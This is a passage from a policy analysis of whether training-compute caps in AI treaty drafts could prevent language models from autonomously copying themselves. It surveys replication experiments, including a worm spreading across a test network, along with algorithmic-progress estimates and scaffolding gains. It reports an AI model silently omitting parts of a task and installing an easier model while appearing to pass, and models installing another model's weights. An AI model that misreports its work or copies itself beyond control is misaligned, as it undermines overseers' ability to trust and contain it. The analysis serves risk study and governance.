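| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion, 10 billion active | Not found | Not found | Level two, 19% | Tokens, post-training |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Not found | Not found | Level two, 33% | Tokens, post-training |
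| Unnamed model in the Toronto worm | Not stated | Not stated | Not found | Level two | All |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Level two, 81%, but installed Qwen's weights | All |
| GPT-5.4 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Level two, 33%, but installed Qwen's weights | All |

Developers may have published figures that are marked "not found" here. The success rates come from Pan and colleagues for copying within one computer, from *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* for copying to a new container, and from Air and colleagues for level two. The second study gives 30% for Qwen2.5 14B in its results but 10% in its introduction. The Mistral estimate is for the July 2024 version, but the version that succeeded in 70% of runs came out that November, so its training compute may be higher.

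The table is incomplete because the Fudan researchers counted 11 successful systems in their second study but named only some of them. It also leaves out the cluster tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where management software handled most of the process of starting the copies.

### What the estimates leave out

No row includes post-training compute, which can be tiny. One entry in *Compute-intensive models* is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Nvidia fine-tuned with about 10^20 FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the original training compute. AI Singapore trained another version on a further 200 billion tokens, which added about 1% to the original compute. Neither example is a good guide to the 2026 models, since a developer may use far more compute on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts.

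The training compute of the model in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* is harder to estimate. The paper describes it only as an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. That limits how many weights the model can have, but not how many tokens it was trained on, so its training compute could be on either side of 10^24 FLOP. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in the test network, and its longest chain reached seven generations. Only machines with a suitable chip received their own copy of the model, and the rest sent their requests to those machines.

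Estimates for closed models have a different weakness, which is that they are often inferred from benchmark scores. For its *Data on AI Models* collection, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, prefers to rely on the developer's own publication, or failing that, on calculations like those above. When a developer publishes too little for either, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. It estimates in this way that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used between 3.2 × 10^24 and 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

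Training-compute estimates based on benchmark scores are reasonable for counting large models, but they can't serve as evidence that compute predicts ability, because deriving them assumes that it does. Plotting replication results against these estimates would partly mean comparing one test score with another.

### Which models each limit would have forbidden

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden all six models in the table that have a compute estimate. But Qwen2.5 14B exceeds the cap by only 60%, and would have been legal if Alibaba had trained it on fewer than about 11 trillion tokens.

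Training compute is less certain for the three newer Qwen models because their token counts are missing. The formula can still be used to calculate how many tokens each model would need to exceed a limit, as shown in the first two columns of figures below. The last column gives the compute for each model if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5 72B. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Alibaba did. They cover only pre-training and assume that Qwen3.6-27B uses all its parameters for every token.

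| Model | Tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | FLOP with 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.2 trillion | 62 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17 trillion | 167 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 56 trillion | 556 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |

On these figures, a cap of 10^24 operations would probably have blocked Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.5-122B is close to the limit. Qwen3.6-35B would have been legal unless Alibaba used more than three times as much data as for the earlier family, or added a great deal of post-training. This is the cap's most serious gap, because Qwen3.6-35B reached level two. A limit on operations favours mixture-of-experts models like this one.

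A rule that counts more kinds of compute could change the result. Under Aguirre's method, for example, Alibaba would have to add the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs helped train the smaller one. An inspector would need the training history of the whole model family to apply that method.

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's reporting threshold, only Mistral Large 2 among the models with estimates would clearly have been illegal. Llama 3.1 70B would have been just under the cap on the hardware estimate, which assumes its chips ran at 40% of peak speed. At 41%, it would have gone over. The three newer Qwen models would have been legal on any plausible amount of pre-training data. The cap would therefore have left nearly all the known self-copying models available, including the ones that reached level two.

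It would also have blocked several models that have never passed an end-to-end test with their own weights, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the first RepliBench results, was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the database.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have forbidden none of the successful models whose training compute has been estimated. Pistillo and colleagues report that Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed this level as the threshold for prohibiting development. The first model to pass it, by Epoch AI's estimates, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. By extrapolation, around 30 models would have passed it by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may already have passed it, but without compute estimates nobody can use their results to support a cap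 at this level.

### Why there is no clean threshold

Mistral Large 2 copied itself in 70% of its runs. Its estimated training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is almost the same as that of GPT-4, which could barely begin the 2023 component tests. Qwen2.5 32B also copied itself in 70% of its runs, with about a sixth of Mistral Large 2's training compute.

The GPT-4 estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, but even the bottom of that range is five times the figure for Qwen2.5 14B. More important, the two models were given different tests. GPT-4 was tested on a wider set of tasks, with scaffolding from early 2023, and was not given its own weights to copy. It might have done much better with Fudan's scaffolding and instructions. The results therefore show that using more compute than a successful model doesn't guarantee success on replication tasks, but not that GPT-4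 was worse than Qwen2.5 14B at copying itself.

The two Llama models are a fairer comparison because they took the same test. They have the same size, token count and reported chip-hours. Yet the second Fudan study found that Llama 3.3 completed 32% more of the replication milestones on average than Llama 3.1, and needed 18% fewer steps when it succeeded. Meta released the newer model less than five months after the older one. Better data or post-training may explain the difference, since the newer model apparently used no more training compute.

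Failures are especially hard to interpret. Gemini 1.0 Ultra did poorly on Google DeepMind's replication tasks, although it used roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times as much compute as Qwen2.5 14B. The Fudan researchers blame such results on weak elicitation and point out that the models that succeeded in their tests ranked well below Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. OpenAI's report on o1 partly supports them. When evaluators checked runs that appeared to pass, they found that the model had silently left out major parts of the task, in several cases by installing an easier model than the one requested. A model that takes such a shortcut may still be able to do the full task, and better instructions might have shown this.

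The table gives an upper limit on the training compute that replication needs, but not a lower one. A confirmed success shows that the amount used can be enough with the data and methods of the time, but a failure doesn't show that the amount is too little, because another team may get more out of the same model. The upper limit for level one is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it will fall whenever a model trained with less compute succeeds.

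The level-two rates also depend on how one counts refusals, which depend more on how a developer trains a model's behaviour than on how much compute the training uses. If a legislator counted refusals as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's rate would fall below Qwen3.6-35B's, even though neither model's abilities would have changed.

No model has been shown to succeed at level three, so there is no upper limit on the training compute it requires. Today's largest models may already have used enough, since nobody has tested them end to end at level three and some might pass.

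### The case for compute as a first filter

Copying a model takes ordinary skills such as planning, reading error messages and trying another approach, and models generally get better at these with more training. On this view, the ability to replicate is a by-product of general competence, so a regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine.

The second Fudan study offers some support for a link between training compute and success. No model with fewer than 14 billion parameters copied itself. Within the Qwen2.5 family, whose models share a developer and training data, the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten runs, the 14-billion one succeeded in three and the 32-billion one in seven. If all three were trained on 18 trillion tokens, occasional success began somewhere between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger Mistral model overcame obstacles about twice as often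 as the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, which never copied itself. In the cluster experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B also copied itself far more often than Llama 3.1 8B.

Pistillo and colleagues add practical reasons for using compute. It can be measured without interpreting a test, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so an inspector could check a developer's claim afterwards. Training is also expensive enough that a well-chosen threshold spares university groups and small firms. They would use the threshold only to decide which models to test, so the developer of a harmless model above it would lose at most the time and money spent on testing.

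This is a good argument for testing every general-purpose model above some fairly low compute threshold, but it gets weaker as the threshold falls. Training Qwen2.5 14B would take about 900,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. At €1.90 an hour, a rental price that *Compute-intensive models* cites for an earlier Mistral model, that comes to about €1.7 million, which many start-ups could afford. A regulator who wanted a safety margin would have to set the threshold lower still, towards 10^23 FLOP. More than 200 models had already passed that level when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. They thought such a low threshold was unwarranted because small general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks, but they published before any of the level-two results.

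### The case against compute as a proxy for one ability

The opposing argument is that replication depends heavily on what a model learned, while a FLOP count measures only how much arithmetic went into training it. The Fudan researchers suspect that recent models can copy themselves partly because of their training data. After ChatGPT came out, people posted a lot of code and tutorials online about running language models and building agents from them, and developers trained later models on that material. GPT-4 finished training before most of it appeared. Two developers could use the same amount of compute on different data and get very different results on this task, even if their models had similar average scores.

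Other causes could also explain much of the difference in success between models. In the second Fudan study, success correlated at 0.71 with language scores and at 0.70 with coding scores, about as strongly as with overall ability. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for roughly half of the variation in success. Training compute is a step further from replication than these benchmark scores are, and it predicts the scores imperfectly too.

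President Biden's order set a separate compute threshold for a specific danger, lowering its reporting threshold to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That exception relied on recognising the models by their data, which Pistillo and colleagues warn could be hard to verify. No comparable data would identify models that can replicate, because the relevant skills come from the code and technical writing that developers put into almost every general-purpose model. The Fudan researchers concede that removing this material would unavoidably make models worse at coding.

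Critics also doubt that any fixed number would stay useful for long. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, expect a legal rule based on a compute threshold to become "both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after being implemented". Winter also co-wrote the article that defends thresholds as a filter. The two positions are compatible because a regulator can correct a filter's mistakes by testing the models it selects and adding other criteria to catch some of those it misses.

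A compute cap has no second stage to correct such mistakes. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid Qwen2.5 14B, which has reached only level one, but could permit Qwen3.6-35B, which has reached level two.

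## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year by a factor of about 3 to 60, according to published estimates. If 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a replicating model today, then 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough in three years at the slowest of these rates. None of the estimates measures replication, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a cap would go out of date. Treaty drafters could lower the limit over time or ban research that makes training more efficient. Each cut makes the limit harder to enforce, and a research ban is burdensome and difficult to verify.

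### What algorithmic progress is

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. They change the model's architecture, improve the procedure that adjusts the weights, and select or write better training data. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress and measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months.

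The name is slightly misleading, because better data may account for most of the gains in language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues this, and its writer worked on some of the estimates below. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. This matters for replication because the Fudan researchers suspected that newer models could copy themselves partly because of their training data.

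### Three estimates and how researchers made them

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of scale and better methods, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI concedes in its essay that this assumption is false and could have distorted the result considerably.

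A second estimate gives a factor of 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same methods, so the researchers could see how much capability rises with compute alone. They called this slope k, and its average was 0.168. At the frontier, better methods added 0.297 points of capability a year on top of what extra compute explained. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

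e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between the model families. Llama 2 gives a factor of about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20. The three families contain only 12 models.

Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher who also worked on its treaty draft, got much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. He measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with record-low training compute and fitted a line to them. By the median slope, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average, about 60-fold.

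These lines rest on very few models, and the individual slopes range from about 2 to about 30,000. A critic commenting on the post argued that newer models are better prepared for the benchmarks, and that many of them get high scores by doing more reasoning at inference, which doesn't count as training compute. When Scher removed two models that the critic thought were driving the result, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic still considered the method unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress. Taking other research into account, Scher estimates a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's essay estimates 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

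The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much improved methods add to capability at the frontier, which matters for forecasting the most advanced models. A treaty drafter needs the catch-up rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, because a cap fails when somebody reproduces that ability with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports treating the two separately. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute and finds that better techniques have their largest effects below the frontier. It also finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

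These studies measured text prediction or average benchmark scores, and none tested whether a model can copy itself. The compute needed for self-replication could fall more slowly or more quickly than the compute needed to reach a given score on those measures. A faster fall is plausible because developers now train models specifically to use tools and carry out long computer tasks, which few did in 2023.

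One of Scher's checks involves models close to those in the replication tests. Qwen2.5 72B, which copied itself in those tests, took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months after its release, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that beat it on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. The newer model would have been legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, at least if inspectors counted only its own pre-training.

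### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose that 10^25 FLOP is just enough for replication today, and that the requirement falls by a factor r every year. After t years it is:

C = 10^25 / r^t

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
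| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

A cap with a tenfold safety margin would therefore last about two years at the slowest rate and less than a year at the two fastest. The rate in the bottom row probably can't continue for three years, because the row ends at about the amount of compute that the inventors of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used for all their published experiments in 2017. But the rate in the third row would still be a serious problem for a treaty. That row ends at 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could perform in about two days.

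The starting point of 10^25 FLOP is also high, since Qwen2.5 14B, released in September 2024, reached level one with about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year would reduce that to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is well below every limit in the treaty drafts except Bilge's threshold for his joint laboratory and the lower tiers that only require approval or monitoring.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Together with the factor of 3 from better methods, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, matching Qwen2.5 14B, whose training run was estimated earlier to cost €1.7 million, would cost about €29,000 three years later.

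### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, the small model (the student) can learn from text written by the larger one (the teacher) or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Both give the student cleaner and more informative examples than ordinary web pages, so it needs fewer of them. Epoch AI's essay describes an early case in which a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

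Most published compute figures leave out the compute used by the teacher model. For example, a student model might be trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a trillion tokens written by a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing the text takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the total would be 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be legal under a cap of 10^24. Aguirre's method also counts the teacher's training, which brings the total to about a hundred times the cap.

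A cap on all new training would prevent stronger teacher models from being developed. According to Epoch AI's essay, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't by itself take a student model beyond what large models can already do. The catch-up rates come from years in which a better teacher appeared every few months, so they would probably fall under a worldwide cap. This would be a strong argument for a cap meant to prevent superintelligence. It helps much less against replication, because the models that people would keep using under the MIRI draft already include some that are very good at installing copies, and students could keep learning from them for years.

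The draft gives inspectors a way to stop distillation. Developers must hand over all their code and training data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off that list, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

### Lowering the limit

Treaty drafters expected this kind of progress. Aguirre and Miotti both provide for revising their limits, Miotti through an annual review. Scher and colleagues allow much faster changes. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

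Thirty days is fast enough, since even at a factor of 16 a year the requirement falls by only about a fifth in a month. With an annual review, the limit would need a margin at least as large as the progress expected before the next review. Knowing when to lower the limit is harder. If the agency waits for a model to replicate in a test, somebody has already trained that model, and its weights will still exist after the limit is lowered.

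Each cut to the limit also brings the ban closer to covering ordinary computers. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in about four years, or in two and a half years at a factor of 6. At 10^22, keeping the two-year delay that the MIRI draft's chip limit provides would mean monitoring anything more powerful than about a sixth of one H100, roughly a high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Barnett (2026) similarly concludes in *The Closing Window* that controlling AI through compute probably becomes infeasible once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

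### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the progress. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a cap can't last without them, partly because progress can come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 7, or two years of average progress, and another such jump could make a limit too high before anyone revised it.

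Article VIII of the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would restrict work on better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many small clusters, new approaches beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Funding, teaching or publishing the banned research would also be illegal.

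The restrictions would affect far more than replication, because they cover methods that make AI cheaper to use. They could, for example, stop someone from reducing a lawful model's electricity consumption. They would also provoke a dispute over free speech. The drafters' precedent is American secrecy law on nuclear weapons, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works.

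Limits on algorithmic research might be partly enforceable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and look for unapproved methods in monitored training runs. Barnett warns that researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, governments may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes, and AI systems that do research themselves would make tracking people much less useful. He also considers past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research, largely because of such political and practical difficulties.

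### Would progress slow without large experiments?

If new methods depended on huge training runs, a cap would slow them down by itself and a research ban might be unnecessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, adding up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft.

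These figures leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with the figures, because a few researchers can invent a method with little compute, but other developers may not know that it is worth adopting until somebody tries it at scale. The compute used to develop new methods is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Barnett calculates that if this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP.

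A cap might also slow progress by keeping developers from training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with an older type of network at different amounts of training compute. The Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a few old ideas that helped more as developers trained larger models. Under a cap, those gains would run out, and compute savings might also shrink as the required compute fell. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to a cap of 10^24 means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

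On this evidence, a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Even a partial slowdown would help. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 each year instead of 6, a limit meant to last three years would need a safety margin of 8 instead of 216. A research ban could reduce the margin further, but it wouldn't cover everything that makes a model more capable. The MIRI draft's definition of restricted methods excludes methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting, so people could presumably keep improving the scaffolding around existing models.

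## Can scaffolding and further training lift a capped model to autonomous replication?

According to a 2025 estimate, longer reasoning and the training that supports it can improve a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Better scaffolding can add to that. A model just short of replication might therefore get there without new pre-training, so a cap would need a safety margin. The margin is hard to choose because estimates of the gain range from nothing to a hundredfold, and none comes from replication tests. A treaty can limit large post-training runs, but FLOP limits don't apply to scaffolding. These methods also have limits. In tests that Anthropic published in October 2026, small models failed the full replication sequence even when they could ask a larger model for help.

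### Four ways to improve a finished model

Engineers can improve a capped model in several ways, only some of which would count toward a training cap. They can improve its scaffolding, for instance by giving it a better memory. They can let it use more inference on each task, so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. They can post-train it on agent work, meaning long tasks that involve tools. They can also divide a task among several models or several copies of one model.

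| Route | What changes | Would a training cap count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding | The software around the model | No |
| More inference per task | How long the model works | No |
| Post-training on agent work | The weights | Yes, if the treaty covers post-training and inspectors can detect the run |
| Several models together | Who does which part of the task | Only if developers train the models to cooperate |

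Even heavy inference uses far less compute than a training run. If a 70-billion-parameter model produced 100 million tokens on a single task, it would use 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about a seventy-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap. The last row of the table may change. Most groups of agents currently cooperate through clever prompts, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicts that developers will train future agents to work together.

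It is often hard to tell which route produced an improvement. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several kinds of scaffolding on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The kinds with higher average scores also cost more to run. The extra inference may have raised the scores, but a better agent also reaches more levels and so runs for longer, which also raises the cost.

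### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the improvement. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need for the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is:

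g = C′ / C

In one example, GPT-3.5 with agent scaffolding beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so on this benchmark the scaffolding helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The scaffolding also used about 80 times as much inference compute. In another example, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine outperformed a model with 20 times its training compute on several benchmarks. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the small model's original training compute.

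Most of the surveyed gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe methods from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since made several of those methods routine, including step-by-step reasoning and training to follow instructions. A model released in 2026 already has much of that benefit, so it can't be added again.

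The measure also doesn't work for agents, because a language model without scaffolding can't run a command. It would fail any replication test no matter how much compute was used to train it, so C′ would not exist. Davidson and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest comparing two agent designs instead.

*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) allows such a comparison on a narrow engineering task, estimating the physical properties of a battery. It tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, the family that did well in Fudan's replication tests. The 14-billion-parameter model had an average error of 4.0% with the full scaffolding, while the 32-billion one had an error of 5.4% without the scaffolding's built-in knowledge of batteries. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used 2.2 times as much compute, so the built-in knowledge more than made up for a 2.2-fold difference in training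 compute. Removing the scaffolding's memory did more harm, leaving the 32-billion model with an error of 33%, slightly worse than the 7-billion model's 30% with the full scaffolding. These results come from only eight cases.

### A measurement from 2025

The best recent figures concern reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, using a curve fitted to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 did about as well as GPT-4o would have with nine times its training compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by around 10, within a range of 1 to 100.

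Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for the original model. Epoch AI compared Claude models and attributes about half of the gain to this training and half to longer thinking at inference. Because gains multiply, each contributes a factor of roughly 3. Even a perfectly enforced limit on post-training would therefore leave the factor of roughly 3 from inference.

Epoch AI's researchers call these estimates highly uncertain, partly because they had little data and ignored other advances in training. About a tenth of the benchmarks they studied showed essentially no gain. The gains were largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. It is also easy to check whether a new copy of a model is running, but much harder to check whether an agent has gone unnoticed or can pay for its servers next month. If this pattern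 holds, reasoning training will help more with copying than with long-term survival.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a model without these improvements needs compute C to replicate, and the improvements are worth a factor of g. The highest safe cap is then:

L = C / g

If C is 10^25 FLOP and g is 10, the cap must be 10^24 or lower. For the same C, a cap just below 10^25 would be enough if g is 1, but the cap must be no higher than 10^23 if g is 100. Underestimating g by a factor of five therefore sets the cap five times too high.

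Using the central estimate of g is therefore much riskier than it looks. To illustrate, we can treat Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 as a 90% interval and assume that the true factor follows a bell curve centered on 10 on a logarithmic scale. The cap then depends on how much risk of failure the treaty's parties will accept.

| Accepted chance that the cap is too high | Factor to allow for | Highest cap |
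|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 20% | 32 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10% | 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5% | 100 | 10^23 FLOP |

Dividing the cap by 10 would leave a 50% chance that it is still too high. Reducing that chance to 5% would require dividing it by 10 again, and the resulting cap would forbid more than 200 existing models.

The right margin depends on how much scaffolding and post-training the starting model already had. Qwen2.5 14B, which took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, had some of both when it copied itself. Its result therefore includes part of g, and the margin only has to cover what a more skilled team could add. A further factor of 3 would put the cap at 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a factor of 10 would put it at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

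Drafters could also count the same progress twice. The previous section's estimates of how quickly compute requirements fall mostly come from the scores of finished models, so they already include better post-training. A drafter who multiplied one of those rates by the full value of g would make the cap too low. Pairing g with the estimate that covers only pre-training, a factor of about 3 a year, would be safer. A cap that had to last two years would then be 10^25 / (10 × 9), or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

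Multiplying the gains from every known technique would also be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people apply several techniques to the same task, though they had too little data to test this. They also found that larger models often benefit more. The factor in the formula has to hold for a model at the cap, so a gain measured on a larger frontier model may overstate the margin.

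### What a change of scaffolding can do

Pan and colleagues say their scaffolding is much of the reason they succeeded with weaker models than those OpenAI and Google had rated at the lowest level of risk. If scaffolding explained the whole difference, it could make up for a large gap in training compute, since Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 30 times as much as the smallest model that succeeded in Fudan's tests. But the tasks and the age of the models also differed. Settling the dispute would require testing one model on the same task with both kinds of scaffolding.

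The ARC-AGI-3 experiments in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* made this kind of comparison, though on games. One version of the scaffolding prompted the agent to report a difficulty and then let it continue. This version scored higher on average than the baseline in every configuration, but it also cost more. A cap on training compute would apply equally to both systems.

This is only an analogy for replication. An agent playing these games doesn't have to find hardware or money, and nobody is trying to stop it.

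Weak models can gain a great deal from better scaffolding, at least on some tasks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffolding that strong models wrote for weaker ones. The strong model saw 5% of the questions from four benchmarks on social reasoning, such as working out what one character believes about another's beliefs. It could revise its scaffolding any number of times before the final test. In the best result, GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 with no change to its weights. Of the two models that received help, the weaker one gained more.

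Most of that improvement came from moving parts of the reasoning into ordinary program code and forcing answers into the right format. On one benchmark, the strong models found rules that could answer the questions almost mechanically. Code can take over a step this way only if a person or model knows in advance what the step requires. Conventional computer worms already spread by fixed rules. A language model adds the ability to handle situations the rules don't cover, and scaffolding helps least with those. In the social-reasoning tests, the remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions.

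Two experiments on replication itself also suggest that scaffolding matters. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) attributes the Toronto worm's success to open-weight models combined with "a well-designed harness", meaning scaffolding. In Anthropic's October tests, a 9-billion-parameter model passed notes on its attempts from one generation to the next. The notes raised its success rate at getting a model running on new hardware from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report.

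A gain of that size could make a large difference over a sequence of steps. Suppose replication took five independent steps with equal success rates. An agent would complete all five about 2% of the time at 45% per step (0.45^5), and about 42% of the time at 84% (0.84^5). This is not an estimate of what the model could do, because the notes helped with only one part of the process. But it shows how better scaffolding could make a rare success common with no change in training compute to signal it.

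### Where the gains run out

Anthropic's small models did not reach that point. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that, of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, completed it without another model in charge.

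The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they couldn't make meaningful use of it. To ask a useful question, an agent has to notice that it is stuck and describe the problem correctly, and a model that gets confused in a long task is likely to be bad at both. Having the large model direct the small ones may work better. In that case, the effectiveness of a cap on new models would depend on who still had access to large models trained before the cap.

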